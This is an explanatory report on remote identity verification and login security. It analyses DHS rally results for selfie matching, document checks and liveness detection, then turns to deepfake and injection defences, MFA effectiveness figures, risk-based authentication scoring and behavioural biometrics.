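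Fatima and colleagues argue that a 10 per cent error rate has to be judged against the alternatives. They say an office visit is less convenient, and a check that asks for a name, birth date and social security number is easier to cheat. That is fair if the refused person can still go to an office, but for someone who lives far from one, the refusal may be final.

### The DHS rally: matching a selfie to a document

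DHS held its Remote Identity Validation Rally in 2025 and published the results between January and March 2026. It tested each of the three parts of a remote check separately, which helps to explain where complete products fail. For every measure, it set a minimum standard and a stricter goal. Companies took part under aliases, and most of those that have since identified themselves had good results.

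The matching test used 16 systems, 1,632 volunteers and three models of phone. Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*, an announcement by an American company that took part, lists the standards:

| Measure | Minimum standard | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Selfies that the software cannot process | 5% | 1% |
| Document photographs that it cannot process | 5% | 1% |
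| False non-match rate (FNMR) | 5% | 1% |
| False match rate (FMR) | 0.05% | 0.01% |

Ten of the 16 systems met every minimum standard and five met every goal, but three rejected more than half of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Yevgeniy Sirotin, who directs SAIC's laboratory, suggested that some systems with high rejection rates were badly configured or had trouble processing the images.

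The selfies caused little difficulty, but some systems failed to find and crop the small photograph on the identity card. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reported that 55 per cent of all errors in the earlier DHS round came from this step.

DHS judged each system by its worst combination of phone and issuing state, so some of the published rates are based on few people. Paravision's highest failure rate in processing documents, 0.35 per cent, was one failure in 298. Two failures would have met the 1 per cent goal and three would have missed it. A narrow pass therefore differs little from a narrow fail, but a system that rejects half of its users has a real fault.

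DHS also compared volunteers with other people of the same age, sex and race, who are more realistic impostors. This raised the median system's false match rate (FMR) 11-fold. The earlier round found a tenfold rise, so the effect is probably not limited to one test. Only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable rates against these impostors. Three stayed below 0.01 per cent, and of those only Paravision also met all the other goals.

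Shufti, another company that met the five-system standard, counted 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000, which is still a low rate for a single attempt. But DHS matched its impostors on age, sex and race, not on facial resemblance. A fraudster who picks the closest face from many stolen licences might succeed more often.

Some services have a person review doubtful cases, and how much this helps seems to depend on the software. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), the ability of about 800 volunteers to catch false matches varied with the algorithm and its security setting. This fits the earlier finding that people struggle when software has already removed the easy cases.

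### The DHS rally: checking the document

Document checks did much worse. Four of the seven systems failed the minimum standard for accepting genuine documents, and five failed the standard for stopping fakes. DHS set the minimum standard at a 10 per cent error rate, according to *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* by Hartley Thompson, the chief executive of Microblink, which had the best overall result. The table combines his figures with those in Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* and *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

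| System | Genuine documents refused | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (Microblink) | 3.15% | 0.88% |
| 5 (Incode) | 0.6% | 13.79% |
| 4 | Over 97% | Over 10% |

System 4 accepted less than 3 per cent of genuine documents but more than 10 per cent of fakes, so its approval would make a document more likely to be fake. System 3 accepted just under 5.7 per cent of fakes, which met the minimum standard, but it was the only system to fail on technical errors.

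Biometric Update concluded that none of the seven systems was robust. That is slightly unfair to Microblink, which met every minimum standard and the goal for stopping fakes, and missed only the goal for accepting genuine documents. But no system met all the goals, and a buyer choosing one at random would probably have got one that failed at stopping fakes.

Microblink's and Incode's systems make different trade-offs between accepting forgeries and refusing honest people. If 100 of 10,000 applicants had forged documents, then at the rally's rates Microblink's system would accept about one forgery and refuse 312 honest people, while Incode's would accept about 14 forgeries and refuse 59 honest people. A bank that lends large sums may prefer Microblink's result, while a service that can check suspicious accounts later may prefer Incode's.

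One reason for the poor results is the design of the cards. Vemury told Nextgov that the security features on physical licences were not necessarily meant for checking online. An officer can tilt a card to see its hologram move or feel the raised print, but an ordinary photograph captures little of this. In the earlier round, the error rates for spotting fakes were so high that DHS kept the details secret to avoid helping forgers.

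It is also unclear how well the results apply to other cards. Biometric Update says the genuine documents came from Maryland and California, but Thompson says they came from 23 states and Washington, DC. The discrepancy matters because accuracy in the earlier round depended on the issuing state as well as the phone.

A better photograph is of limited help because the software still has to judge a card by its appearance. Many passports have a chip with digitally signed data, which a phone can read and check. For licences, Fatima and colleagues suggest comparing the details with the issuing office's records. A forger would then have to copy a real person's details exactly, although a stolen genuine licence would still pass.

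### The DHS rally: liveness detection

A liveness test can wrongly accept an attack, such as a mask or a photograph on a screen, or wrongly refuse a genuine user. The standard names for the rates of these errors are the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), respectively. As with the two matching errors, changing the settings to lower one rate usually raises the other, so neither rate is of much use alone.

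The rally tested 12 passive systems, which analyse a picture without asking the user to do anything, and six active ones, which have the user take part in a live capture and often ask them to move. It used 645 volunteers and three classes of attack. Paravision's *Only Passive System to Meet All DHS RIVR PAD Thresholds* (2026) describes Class A as printouts and screen replays, Class B as masks and cut-out photographs, and Class C as more expensive attacks that use specialised equipment.

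Eight of the 12 passive systems met the minimum standard for genuine users, but only one, Paravision's, met the minimum standard for stopping attacks. Most of the passive products were therefore convenient for honest people and for attackers too. Among the six active systems, three met at least the minimum standard for attacks and two met the one for genuine users. Only the system from IDEMIA Public Security met both. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives rates for the leading systems:

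| System | Type | Attacks accepted | Genuine users refused | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | About 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| IDEMIA Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 6% | About 18 seconds |

The next-best passive system accepted attacks at a rate of about 14 per cent, eight times Paravision's. Incode, which came second, points out that the published figure covers only the type of attack that a system handled worst. A product that stopped three types completely but missed 13 per cent of a fourth would score 13 per cent. Incode has an interest in making this point, but it is right that the figure is not the share of all attacks that succeed. The figure is still a sensible measure of security, because a determined attacker will keep using whatever works.

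A low success rate per attack is less reassuring if the attacker can retry. An attack with a 1.7 per cent chance of success has about a 16 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.983^10). A service therefore needs to limit retries, even though this will sometimes lock out a genuine user with a bad camera.

Identy.io reports that its system accepted no attacks in the DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation, but it also refused some genuine users. The company's own account, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), gives a refusal rate of 3.4 per cent on Android phones and about 6 per cent on iPhones. It also says that several other systems accepted Class A attacks, the simplest type.

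Older people may find active tests harder. In the earlier DHS round, active systems wrongly refused 9 per cent of people aged 18 to 45 and 20 per cent of those aged 46 and over. Paravision, which sells a passive system, reports that some active systems in the rally also made more errors with older users.

### Dim rooms and unaided selfies

The rally's passive systems worked on pictures that DHS had already collected, but customers at home take their own, often in the evening under one lamp. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026), a study for DHS, tested how these conditions affect genuine users. It used nine commercial passive systems and 634 volunteers, who were photographed in September 2024 on three models of phone.

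Staff guided the volunteers in good office light in one setting and in near darkness in another. In the third, the light was good, but the volunteers followed instructions on the screen and an app took the picture automatically. A system passed if it refused fewer than 3 per cent of genuine users on every phone. The companies had set their products to a target of 1 per cent.

| Setting | Systems that passed |
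|---|---|
| Office light, with staff | 7 of 9 |
| Office light, automatic capture | 4 of 9 |
| Low light, with staff | 1 of 9 |

In low light, one product refused 66 per cent of people using an iPhone but 4 per cent of those using a Samsung phone. It refused nobody in office light. Another product refused up to 44 per cent of people even in office light.

Howard and colleagues also estimated that, for a typical system, low light multiplied the odds of refusal by about four and automatic capture by about two. These odds are the chance of being refused divided by the chance of being accepted. A system that refuses 1.4 per cent of people in office light would then refuse 2.8 per cent with automatic capture and 5.4 per cent in low light.

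The study tested no attacks, so a lenient system could have passed. But the researchers point to an indirect security risk. If customers complain about refusals, a company may loosen the liveness setting for everyone, and the product will then miss more attacks even in good light. Prompting customers to turn on a lamp would be safer.

Some people have difficulty taking the picture. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) reports interviews with 16 blind and low-vision people about identity checks for US government services. They described apps they could not use without other people's help and having to prove their identity repeatedly. Sixteen interviews cannot establish an error rate, but most accuracy tests would also miss these failures to take a usable picture.

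### The best parts together

A buyer could combine the leading products from the rally. Paravision's matcher failed to process at most 0.35 per cent of document photographs and wrongly rejected fewer than 0.08 per cent of people. Microblink's document check refused 3.15 per cent and Paravision's liveness test about 0.5 per cent. If the errors are independent, the combination accepts

0.9965 × 0.9992 × 0.9685 × 0.995 ≈ 96%

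of genuine users. This is much better than the 89.5 per cent for the best complete product in the GSA study, although DHS volunteers used three good phones at a test site and GSA's participants used whatever they owned. Nobody has published a test of this combination on ordinary customers.

Most of the remaining refusals would come from the document check. Security would also depend on parts of the system other than the face matcher. Someone who borrowed a lookalike's genuine licence would succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts, a forger using his own photograph about once in 114, and someone using the most effective type of fake face about once in 59. An even better matcher will hardly reduce a company's fraud, because fraudsters can already use a forged document or a fake face instead.

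### Masks, morphs, deepfakes and injection attacks

The rally's liveness test covered objects that an attacker presents to a camera. The most elaborate example is a mask, which has the shape of a real face, unlike a flat photograph, but may reflect light differently from skin and may not move naturally with the mouth and eyes. Liveness software looks for such signs, and products in the rally differed greatly in how well they found them.

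A morphed photograph blends pictures of two people so that face software accepts either of them as a match. The danger is greatest where a country lets passport applicants supply their own photographs. If a morph gets into a genuine passport, the applicant's accomplice can pass all three parts of a remote check, because the document is genuine, the face matches and the person is live.

Passport offices can prevent the use of morphed photographs by taking the photograph themselves, but detecting morphs is less certain. In guidance from August 2025, NIST reported that software examining a single picture could find up to 100 per cent of morphs made with a familiar program, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of genuine pictures. With unfamiliar programs, the detection rate could fall below 40 per cent. The rate varied less, from 72 to 90 per cent, when the software also had a trusted second photograph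 of the person. A border gate takes such a photograph anyway, so it is better placed to catch a morph than an office that sees only the application.

A deepfake is a picture, video or audio recording that AI has made or altered to imitate someone. Fraudsters can show one to the camera, or bypass the camera and feed it in directly, which is called an injection attack. Deepfakes and injection attacks need different defences, because an injected recording of a real person contains no AI fakery to detect.

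Fraudsters can inject images of documents too. According to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of document fraud, an injected image may have no trace of paper, printing or a camera sensor. Software then has to look for other faults, such as text or a layout that does not belong on that kind of card. Detectors trained for one setting have tended to do poorly in others, according to the same survey.

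One way to protect face checks is to verify where the video comes from. In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), who work for Verigram, a company in Kazakhstan, trained a model on technical data from sessions with real users to recognise software that imitates a camera. They report that the method identified injection attempts, and that earlier publications give little guidance on building or evaluating such detectors.

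Another defence uses the phone's motion sensors. People cannot hold a phone perfectly still, so a selfie taken with no hand movement is suspicious. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes this as an additional signal. It describes its experiments as a first benchmark that does not amount to the full injection test in the European standard.

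*A-Live* (2026) reports a larger test of a similar idea. The system accepted nine of 61,000 fake attempts on Android phones (0.015 per cent) and none of 40,000 on iPhones. It wrongly refused 13 of 3,000 genuine attempts on Android and 8 of 2,500 on iPhones. No system in the rally had both error rates this low, but A-Live's developers tested their own product and chose the attacks. The fake Android attempts ran on a device farm, a bank of phones under remote control, and a motion test may find it unusually easy to detect a phone that nobody is holding.

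The Chinese company Ping An reported over 96 per cent accuracy in detecting deepfakes in trials organised by Hong Kong's banking regulator (Liang, 2026, *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox*). Suppose the software were 96 per cent accurate for both real and fake applicants, and 100 of every 100,000 applicants were deepfakes. It would catch 96 of them, but it would also flag almost 4,000 honest people. A bank could therefore use a flag as a reason to ask for more proof, but not to refuse an account outright.

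### Cloned voices

Banks that recognise callers by voice face the same problem, but have no picture to examine. Software can clone a voice from a short recording, and many people have recordings of themselves online. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-powered Voice Clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time. Listeners correctly recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Voice cloning has improved since then, so relying on call-centre workers to hear the difference offers little protection.

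Software can look for signs of a synthetic voice that people miss, but a telephone line removes much of the voice's detail. No public test comparable to the DHS rally covers many commercial voice-checking products, using both genuine callers and cloned voices on ordinary phone lines. A bank can avoid relying on the voice by asking the caller to confirm the request in its app.

### How common are these attacks?

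There is no independent count of how often masks, morphs, deepfakes or injection attacks occur, or how many succeed. Many of the published figures come from companies that sell detection, which can count only the attacks their products detect. These companies also use different words for the same thing. *Beyond ‘deepfake’* (Singal, 2026) reports that researchers at the identity company Persona and the University at Buffalo have proposed a common set of terms for selfie fraud. If companies adopted these terms, their counts would at least be comparable.

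General fraud figures don't measure how often people defeat remote identity checks. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that fraudsters took up to $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, and called identity fraud a major contributor. But it could not determine how much of the government's total fraud losses came from stolen or false identities. Congress also did not at first require any documents for one of the new unemployment programmes, so a good part of the loss occurred where there were no checks to defeat.

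The companies' own records are not much clearer. Vemury told Nextgov that providers often depend on their customers to tell them how much fraud gets through and how many real people the software blocks. A refusal looks like a success whether the applicant was a fraudster or an honest person with a scratched licence. When someone gives up halfway, the service has even less evidence and cannot tell whether they were a fraudster or an honest applicant who lost patience.

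## What do biometrics and risk scoring add to multi-factor authentication?

In a passkey login, the cryptographic key on the phone stops attackers who have only a stolen password. The face or fingerprint check mainly protects customers if someone else gets their phone. Risk scoring helps a service decide which logins need more proof. Microsoft researchers found that multi-factor authentication (MFA) cut account takeovers by about 99 per cent, but it helps much less if the service also lets people in by a weaker method.

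### Matching on the phone or on a server

A bank can leave the comparison of faces to the customer's phone, as a passkey does, or have the phone send the face or voice to a server. The two designs differ at almost every step:

| Step | Passkey | Face or voice sent to a server |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Phone stores the template and makes a key pair for one website | Server stores the template |
| Login | Phone compares the face, then signs the server's challenge | Server compares the face or voice |
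| What the bank receives | A signature | An image, a recording or a template |
| Who sets the threshold | The phone's maker | The bank or its supplier |
| What an impostor needs | The phone, plus a matching face or the PIN | A matching or fake sample |
| Replacing a lost phone | Customer needs a copy of the key or another proof of identity | Customer can log in from a new phone |

Matching biometrics on a server is easier to attack on a large scale than matching them on the user's device. If a voice system has a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, a fraudster who tried his own voice on a million accounts by phone would match about 100 of them. To attack passkeys the same way, he would have to steal a million phones. A bank can limit the damage by blocking repeated calls and asking for a second factor.

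A break-in at the server can also expose everyone's templates, which thieves can use to approximate the original samples. Grother points out that digital copies of fingerprints are much harder to find than pictures of faces, so a fingerprint leak would give thieves something they could not easily get elsewhere.

The server design also has advantages. It works over an ordinary telephone line, and the bank can replace a poor algorithm for all its customers at once. A customer who loses the only phone holding their passkey has to go through account recovery, which may rely on a selfie check with the weaknesses already described. Apple, Google and several password managers reduce this problem by copying passkeys between a customer's devices, but this makes the account that holds the copies worth attacking.

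### What the face adds to a passkey

In a phishing attack, a fake website collects the customer's password and one-time code and passes both to the real bank within seconds. This fails against a passkey because the phone ties each key to a web address and will not use the bank's key on any other site. The protection is the same whether the customer unlocks the key with their face or a PIN, and the bank usually cannot tell which they used.

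Most attackers never reach the face check. More than 97 per cent of identity attacks in Microsoft's 2025 data were attacks on passwords, according to The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks*. The face check matters when someone else has the phone. The people with the easiest access to it are often the owner's relatives, and Apple's false match rate of one in a million may greatly understate the chance that a relative's face will match.

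### Requiring two factors

Suppose that a face check accepts 0.1 per cent of impostors and rejects 3 per cent of customers. A one-time code accepts 2 per cent of impostors, because they trick the customer into reading it out, and rejects 1 per cent of customers, because the message never arrives. The service can require both factors or accept either one. If the errors are independent, the results are:

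| Rule | Impostors accepted | Customers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Face only | 0.1% | 3% |
| Code only | 2% | 1% |
| Face and code | 0.002% | 3.97% |
| Face or code | 2.1% | 0.03% |

When the service requires both checks, an impostor has to beat both, so the false acceptance rates multiply to give 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. A customer also has to pass both, which happens in 0.97 × 0.99 = 96.03 per cent of logins. The false rejection rates of 3 and 1 per cent therefore roughly add up, to about 4 per cent.

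Accepting either factor reverses this. Hardly any customers get locked out, but 2.1 per cent of impostors get in, slightly more than with the code alone. Improving the face check would barely change that number, because an attacker can skip the face check and attack the code. A login with a fallback is therefore only as secure as its weakest route, or slightly less.

The figure of 1 in 50,000 is also correct only if the two factors fail independently, and often they don't. The chance of beating both is the chance of beating the code multiplied by the chance that someone *who has beaten the code* also beats the face check. A brother in the same house might read the code off a locked screen and pass the face check one time in ten. For impostors like him, the combined rate would be 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 500, which is 100 times as high.

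### Passwords as the weakest route

Most websites that offer passkeys still accept a password, so they keep the weaknesses of passwords. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026) reports a scan of the 100,000 most popular websites, in which only 11.3 per cent of the sites scanned supported passkeys, though that is 62 times as many sites as the largest directory compiled by hand listed. Support was concentrated among the busiest sites. It often came through another company's login service, so the security of many accounts may depend on a single one.

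Even people who know about passkeys often still use passwords. Pogorelec (2026), in *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*, reported a survey for the security companies Yubico and Okta in which 87 per cent of security professionals knew about passkeys, but 43 per cent still logged in to work with a password. Both companies sell alternatives to passwords. Muncaster (2026), in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*, described similar data from the password manager Dashlane. A count of passkey logins is a poor measure of security because it does not show how many of those accounts can still be opened with a password.

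Microsoft announced on its Security Blog in 2026 that it had made passkeys the default in Entra ID, its login service for organisations. The default helps only if an organisation also removes or restricts weaker login options.

Attackers can also get in through account recovery, which may be the easiest route for some accounts. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) cites earlier data on a set of accounts in which only 6.39 per cent of users had turned on MFA but about 62 per cent had registered a phone for recovery. If a text message to that phone is enough to reset the password, anyone who takes over the number can get into the account.

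### Three attempts

Services usually let people try again after a failed biometric check. If errors are independent, the benefit seems to far outweigh the added risk. A customer whom the face check rejects 3 per cent of the time fails three times in a row with probability 0.03³, or 0.0027 per cent. An impostor with a 0.1 per cent chance per attempt succeeds at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − 0.999³, or about 0.3 per cent. Allowing three attempts therefore roughly triples false acceptances but cuts false rejections by a factor of more than 1,000.

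The calculation fails because errors tend to recur for the same person. Someone who blinked will probably pass on the next attempt, but a person with worn fingertips, or whose face the camera underexposes, may fail every time.

Suppose instead that 2 per cent of customers always fail and the rest fail 1 per cent of the time. The average failure rate for a single attempt is still about 3 per cent, but after three attempts about 2 per cent of customers are still locked out. Suppose also that one impostor in 1,000 looks enough like the customer to match every time, while the others never match.

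| Error | One attempt | Three attempts, independent errors | Three attempts, recurring errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostors accepted | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Customers rejected | 3% | 0.003% | 2% |

Retries are then less dangerous than the simple formula predicts, but they also help honest people far less. In this example, about 740 times as many customers are locked out as the formula predicts.

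A 3 per cent rejection rate across repeated logins could mean that everyone who logs in daily has to try again about once a month, or that 3 in 100 customers can never use the system. A test that reports only an average gives both systems the same score, so a buyer should ask how many people failed every attempt.

### How much MFA reduces account takeover

The most detailed figures come from *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* by Microsoft researchers Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023). They studied accounts that organisations provide to their staff and customers, using cases of suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists examined the logs for a sample of these cases to find out which accounts an attacker had taken over. The researchers then drew random samples of all accounts to estimate what share of takeovers the specialists had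 seen, and scaled up the count accordingly.

They estimated that attackers took over 0.0079 per cent of accounts with MFA and 1.0071 per cent of accounts without it. The reduction in risk is

1 − 0.0079 / 1.0071 ≈ 99.2%.

This is a comparison between accounts, not an experiment. Organisations that require MFA probably protect themselves better in other ways, which would make MFA look more effective than it is. Takeovers that raised no suspicion could not have reached the specialists. The figure also measures the combined effect of MFA and risk scoring, because Microsoft issued the MFA challenge when it noticed suspicious activity.

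A separate part of the study avoids some of these problems. Meyer and colleagues identified 7,861 accounts with MFA for which attackers had the right password and tried to use it. MFA stopped 98.56 per cent of these attacks, so roughly 113 accounts were compromised. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66 per cent of cases, and Microsoft's authenticator app failed in just under 1 per cent. The researchers describe text messages as 40.8 per cent less effective than the app, but this figure compares failure rates. Text messages stopped about 98.3 per cent of attacks, and the app stopped about 99 per cent.

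Google's results look much weaker. By the end of 2021 it had automatically turned on two-step verification for 150 million accounts, and it reported a 50 per cent fall in account theft, according to *Simple But Not Secure* (2024). The gap is probably partly because Google was already challenging suspicious logins, which left fewer attacks for the new step to stop. Consumers may also face a different mix of attacks than office workers do.

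The overall share of attacks that MFA prevents depends heavily on the mix of attacks. Meyer and colleagues quote a 2019 Google study in which challenges and MFA prevented 100 per cent of automated attacks, 96 per cent of bulk phishing and 76 per cent of attacks aimed at a particular person. If 95 of every 100 attacks are automated, four are bulk phishing and one is targeted, the overall figure is 99.6 per cent. A journalist or company director who has been targeted can expect a rate closer to 76 per cent, unless they use a method that resists phishing.

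More recent evidence on the size of the effect is hard to find. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) repeats that MFA blocks over 99 per cent of unauthorised access attempts but shows no new calculation. Microsoft's (2026) summary of the next edition still lists passkeys and other phishing-resistant MFA among the best safeguards, without giving a percentage.

### Attacks that MFA does not stop

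Some attackers wait until the customer has logged in. Websites store a small file, called a cookie, in the browser so that the customer doesn't have to log in again on every page. Someone who steals the right cookie can pass for a device the service already trusts and skip the second factor. A passkey doesn't prevent this, because the thief never has to log in. Microsoft reported a rapid rise in 2025 in programs that collect passwords and login tokens such as these cookies from infected computers.

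The European Union requires two factors for many electronic payments, a rule known as strong customer authentication. According to the EBA (2025), the EU's banking regulator, the rule still works against the kinds of fraud lawmakers designed it to prevent. But fraudsters increasingly persuade customers to make the payment themselves, and these customers pass every check honestly. Total payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, although it remained at about 0.002 per cent of the value of all payments.

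*Police Urge Passkey Use After Surge in Cybercrime Profits* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that British police urged people to use passkeys in October 2026, after criminals' revenue from account takeovers rose 417 per cent in a year. That rise alone is not evidence that MFA fails, because we would also need to know how many of the victims had it.

### How a login gets a risk score

To score a login, a service compares signals such as the network address, country, browser and time of day with those from the customer's earlier logins. The service lets the customer in if the score is low, asks for more proof if it is higher, and may block the login if it is very high.

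Companies rarely explain their risk-scoring methods, so researchers have to infer them by testing the services. In *Is This Really You?*, Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth (2020) tested eight popular services to find out which signals they used. Makowski and Pöhn (2023) retested Google, Amazon and Facebook in *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* and found that several kinds of unusual login rarely triggered a challenge. Google also treated accounts differently depending on how the researchers had created them.

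One published formula, which large services probably use in some form, multiplies a ratio for each signal. For a user *u* and signals with the values *v*₁ to *vₙ*, the score is

*S* = [*p*(*v*₁) / *p*(*v*₁ | *u*)] × … × [*p*(*vₙ*) / *p*(*vₙ* | *u*)] × *p*(*u* | attack) / *p*(*u* | legitimate).

Here *p*(*v*₁) is the share of all logins with that value, and *p*(*v*₁ | *u*) is the share of this user's logins with it. A value that is common for the user but rare for others lowers the score, because a thief is unlikely to match it by chance.

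Suppose that a customer's home network accounts for 10 per cent of all logins and 80 per cent of hers, and her browser for 30 per cent of all logins and 90 per cent of hers. The two ratios are 0.125 and 0.33, which multiply to give a score of 0.042. On holiday she logs in from a borrowed laptop on the hotel's network. The network accounts for 0.5 per cent of all logins and 0.5 per cent of hers, and the laptop's browser for 20 per cent of all logins but only 2 per cent of hers. The ratios are now 1 and 10, so her score is 10, which is 240 times as high as at home. If she had never used that network before, its share of her logins would be zero, and the software would have to substitute a small number to avoid an infinite score.

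The last part of the formula gives higher risk scores to people who seldom log in. Without data on who is under attack, the service assumes that every account is an equally likely target. The denominator, *p*(*u* | legitimate), is the user's share of all logins. Someone who logs in a tenth as often as another user therefore gets a score ten times as high, even if their signals are the same.

The service also has to decide what score justifies a challenge. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) treats this as a choice between accepting, challenging and rejecting, in which the system weighs the expected loss from fraud against the trouble to customers and the exposure of their data. In a simplified version, a challenge pays for itself if

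chance of an impostor × loss × share of impostors stopped > cost of the challenge.

Suppose a challenge stops 90 per cent of impostors and costs an average of 45 cents in lost time and goodwill. A bank should then challenge a $500 transfer when the chance of fraud exceeds 0.1 per cent, and a $5 purchase when it exceeds 10 per cent. The 45 cents is only an average, however, and the cost is far higher for a customer who cannot complete the challenge and misses a rent payment.

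### Evidence from 31 million logins

Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, tested the formula on 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million customers of Telenor, a Norwegian telephone company. The data covered the year from February 2020. They replayed the genuine logins in order and calculated the score each would have received. They then compared these scores with those of simulated attackers, who all had the right password but imitated the victim to different degrees.

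The table shows how often the system would have challenged a typical genuine customer with 12 earlier logins, depending on the share of attackers it had to catch.

| Attackers caught | Attacker from anywhere in the world | Attacker in the victim's country | Attacker who also imitates the victim's device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | Every 2 logins | Every 1.7 | Every 1.5 |
| 99.5% | Every 4 | Every 3 | Every 2.4 |
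| 99% | Every 6 | Every 4 | Every 4 |
| 98% | Every 12 | Every 6 | Every 6 |

Catching 99.9 per cent of attackers from anywhere, rather than 98 per cent, means challenging legitimate customers six times as often. This is probably not worthwhile for most services, especially as 97 per cent of the attacks that the researchers identified came from a different country and were fairly easy to spot.

The data also included 87 accounts that Telenor's security team knew attackers had taken over. The system would have caught 78 per cent of these while challenging customers about once every six logins. To catch 94 per cent, it would have had to challenge customers at every login, which would remove any advantage over ordinary MFA.

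"Caught" means that the system would have asked for more proof or blocked the login. An attacker who controls the victim's email could still pass a challenge sent to it, so these percentages are an upper limit on the protection. Customers at many services would also face more frequent challenges than these results suggest. The average Telenor customer logged in only 3.8 times, and after so few logins the system would have needed to challenge customers at every second login to catch 99.5 per cent of even the crudest attackers.

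Small mistakes in the settings can have large effects. With a simpler scoring method, a tiny change in the limit cut the detection rate for attackers in the victim's own country from 96 to 53 per cent. Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (2021), in *What's in Score for Website Users*, had already warned of this after observing 780 users of a small website for 1.8 years. A company that never tests its risk scoring on its own logins may have much less protection than it thinks.

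### Who gets more challenges

People who log in less often face challenges at a larger share of their logins. When Wiefling and colleagues set the system to catch 99 per cent of attackers in the victim's country, the typical daily user faced a challenge every fourth login. People who logged in once a week or less faced one almost every time. Their browsers and network addresses were more likely to have changed since the last visit, and the formula also assigns higher risk to people who log in rarely.

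The researchers think most people will tolerate one challenge a month. They warn that a customer who meets an unexpected challenge after several months may be unable to complete it, for example because the code goes to an old phone number. They advise services with many infrequent users to accept catching a smaller share of attackers.

Telenor's data contained no ages, disabilities or other personal characteristics, so the study cannot show directly whether some groups fare worse. The way the score works suggests that travellers are at risk, because they change both country and network. The study covered the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when Norwegians travelled little, so it may understate the trouble travellers have in a normal year.

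People who use privacy tools have a similar problem. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the customer's real network address, which is also why the researchers' simulated attackers used VPNs. Services also keep lists of suspicious networks. Microsoft found that 20 of the more than 50,000 networks that carry logins every day accounted for over 80 per cent of one common type of password-guessing attack. Blocking those networks is sensible, but an honest customer whose VPN runs on one of them will look like an attacker.

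Shared computers can cause risk scoring to flag legitimate users or miss impostors. A customer who uses different machines in a public library has no regular device for the system to recognise. A couple who share a laptop at home have nearly identical signals, so the score gives little protection if one of them logs in as the other.

For older and disabled customers, the challenge may matter more than the score. Someone with poor eyesight or a hand tremor may be unable to find a code in another app and type it before it expires. A service could check this by counting, for each age group and for screen reader users, how many people receive a challenge and how many of those never get in. It would have to collect sensitive data, and Wiefling, Tolsdorf and Lo Iacono (2023) point out in *Privacy Considerations for Risk-Based Authentication Systems* that the login signals already raise privacy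 problems.

### Typing and swiping

Behavioural biometrics add the customer's movements to the risk score. When the customer types, the software measures how long each key stays down and how much time passes before the next keystroke. On a phone, it can also record the speed and curve of a swipe and the angle at which the customer holds the phone.

A simple method compares each measurement with the customer's own average. If she usually holds down the *e* key for 90 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 10, a hold of 120 milliseconds is three standard deviations away. The software adds up these differences across all the keys and treats a large total as suspicious.

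In *Comparing Anomaly-Detection Algorithms for Keystroke Dynamics*, Killourhy and Maxion (2009) had 51 people type the same password 400 times each. The best of 14 methods had an equal error rate of 9.6 per cent, which is the error rate when false matches and false non-matches are equally common. Using neural networks, Acien, Morales and colleagues (2021) later reported lower rates in *TypeNet*, of 2.2 per cent on ordinary keyboards and 9.2 per cent on touchscreens, which people now mostly use to log in to their banks. Current products may well be more accurate than the systems in either study.

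Even an error rate of 2.2 per cent is far too high for a bank to lock people out based on typing alone. With a million logins a day, the bank would wrongly reject 22,000 customers. Typing can still be useful as one signal among several, because a thief with the right password and a convincing network address may not know how the victim types.

Behavioural checks can also continue after the login, so they may detect someone who has stolen a cookie. *A Systematic Review of Context- and Behavior-Aware Adaptive Authentication in Mobile Environments* (2025) found that 62 per cent of the papers it covered dealt with continuous authentication, but only 38 per cent dealt with false alarms. A broken wrist, a new keyboard or a worsening tremor changes how a person types, so false alarms will probably recur for the same people until the software adapts to their new pattern.

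### Voice login

Voice checks usually run on a server, with the disadvantages of that design, and cloned voices have made them even riskier. They also have trouble with ordinary changes in how people speak. In *InterBias-SV*, Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026) analysed about 12 million comparisons from 12 models. Seven of the models were trained to tell speakers apart, and their equal error rates, averaged over 17 experiments, ranged from 9.8 to 18.1 per cent. The other five, which are general speech models, did much worse.

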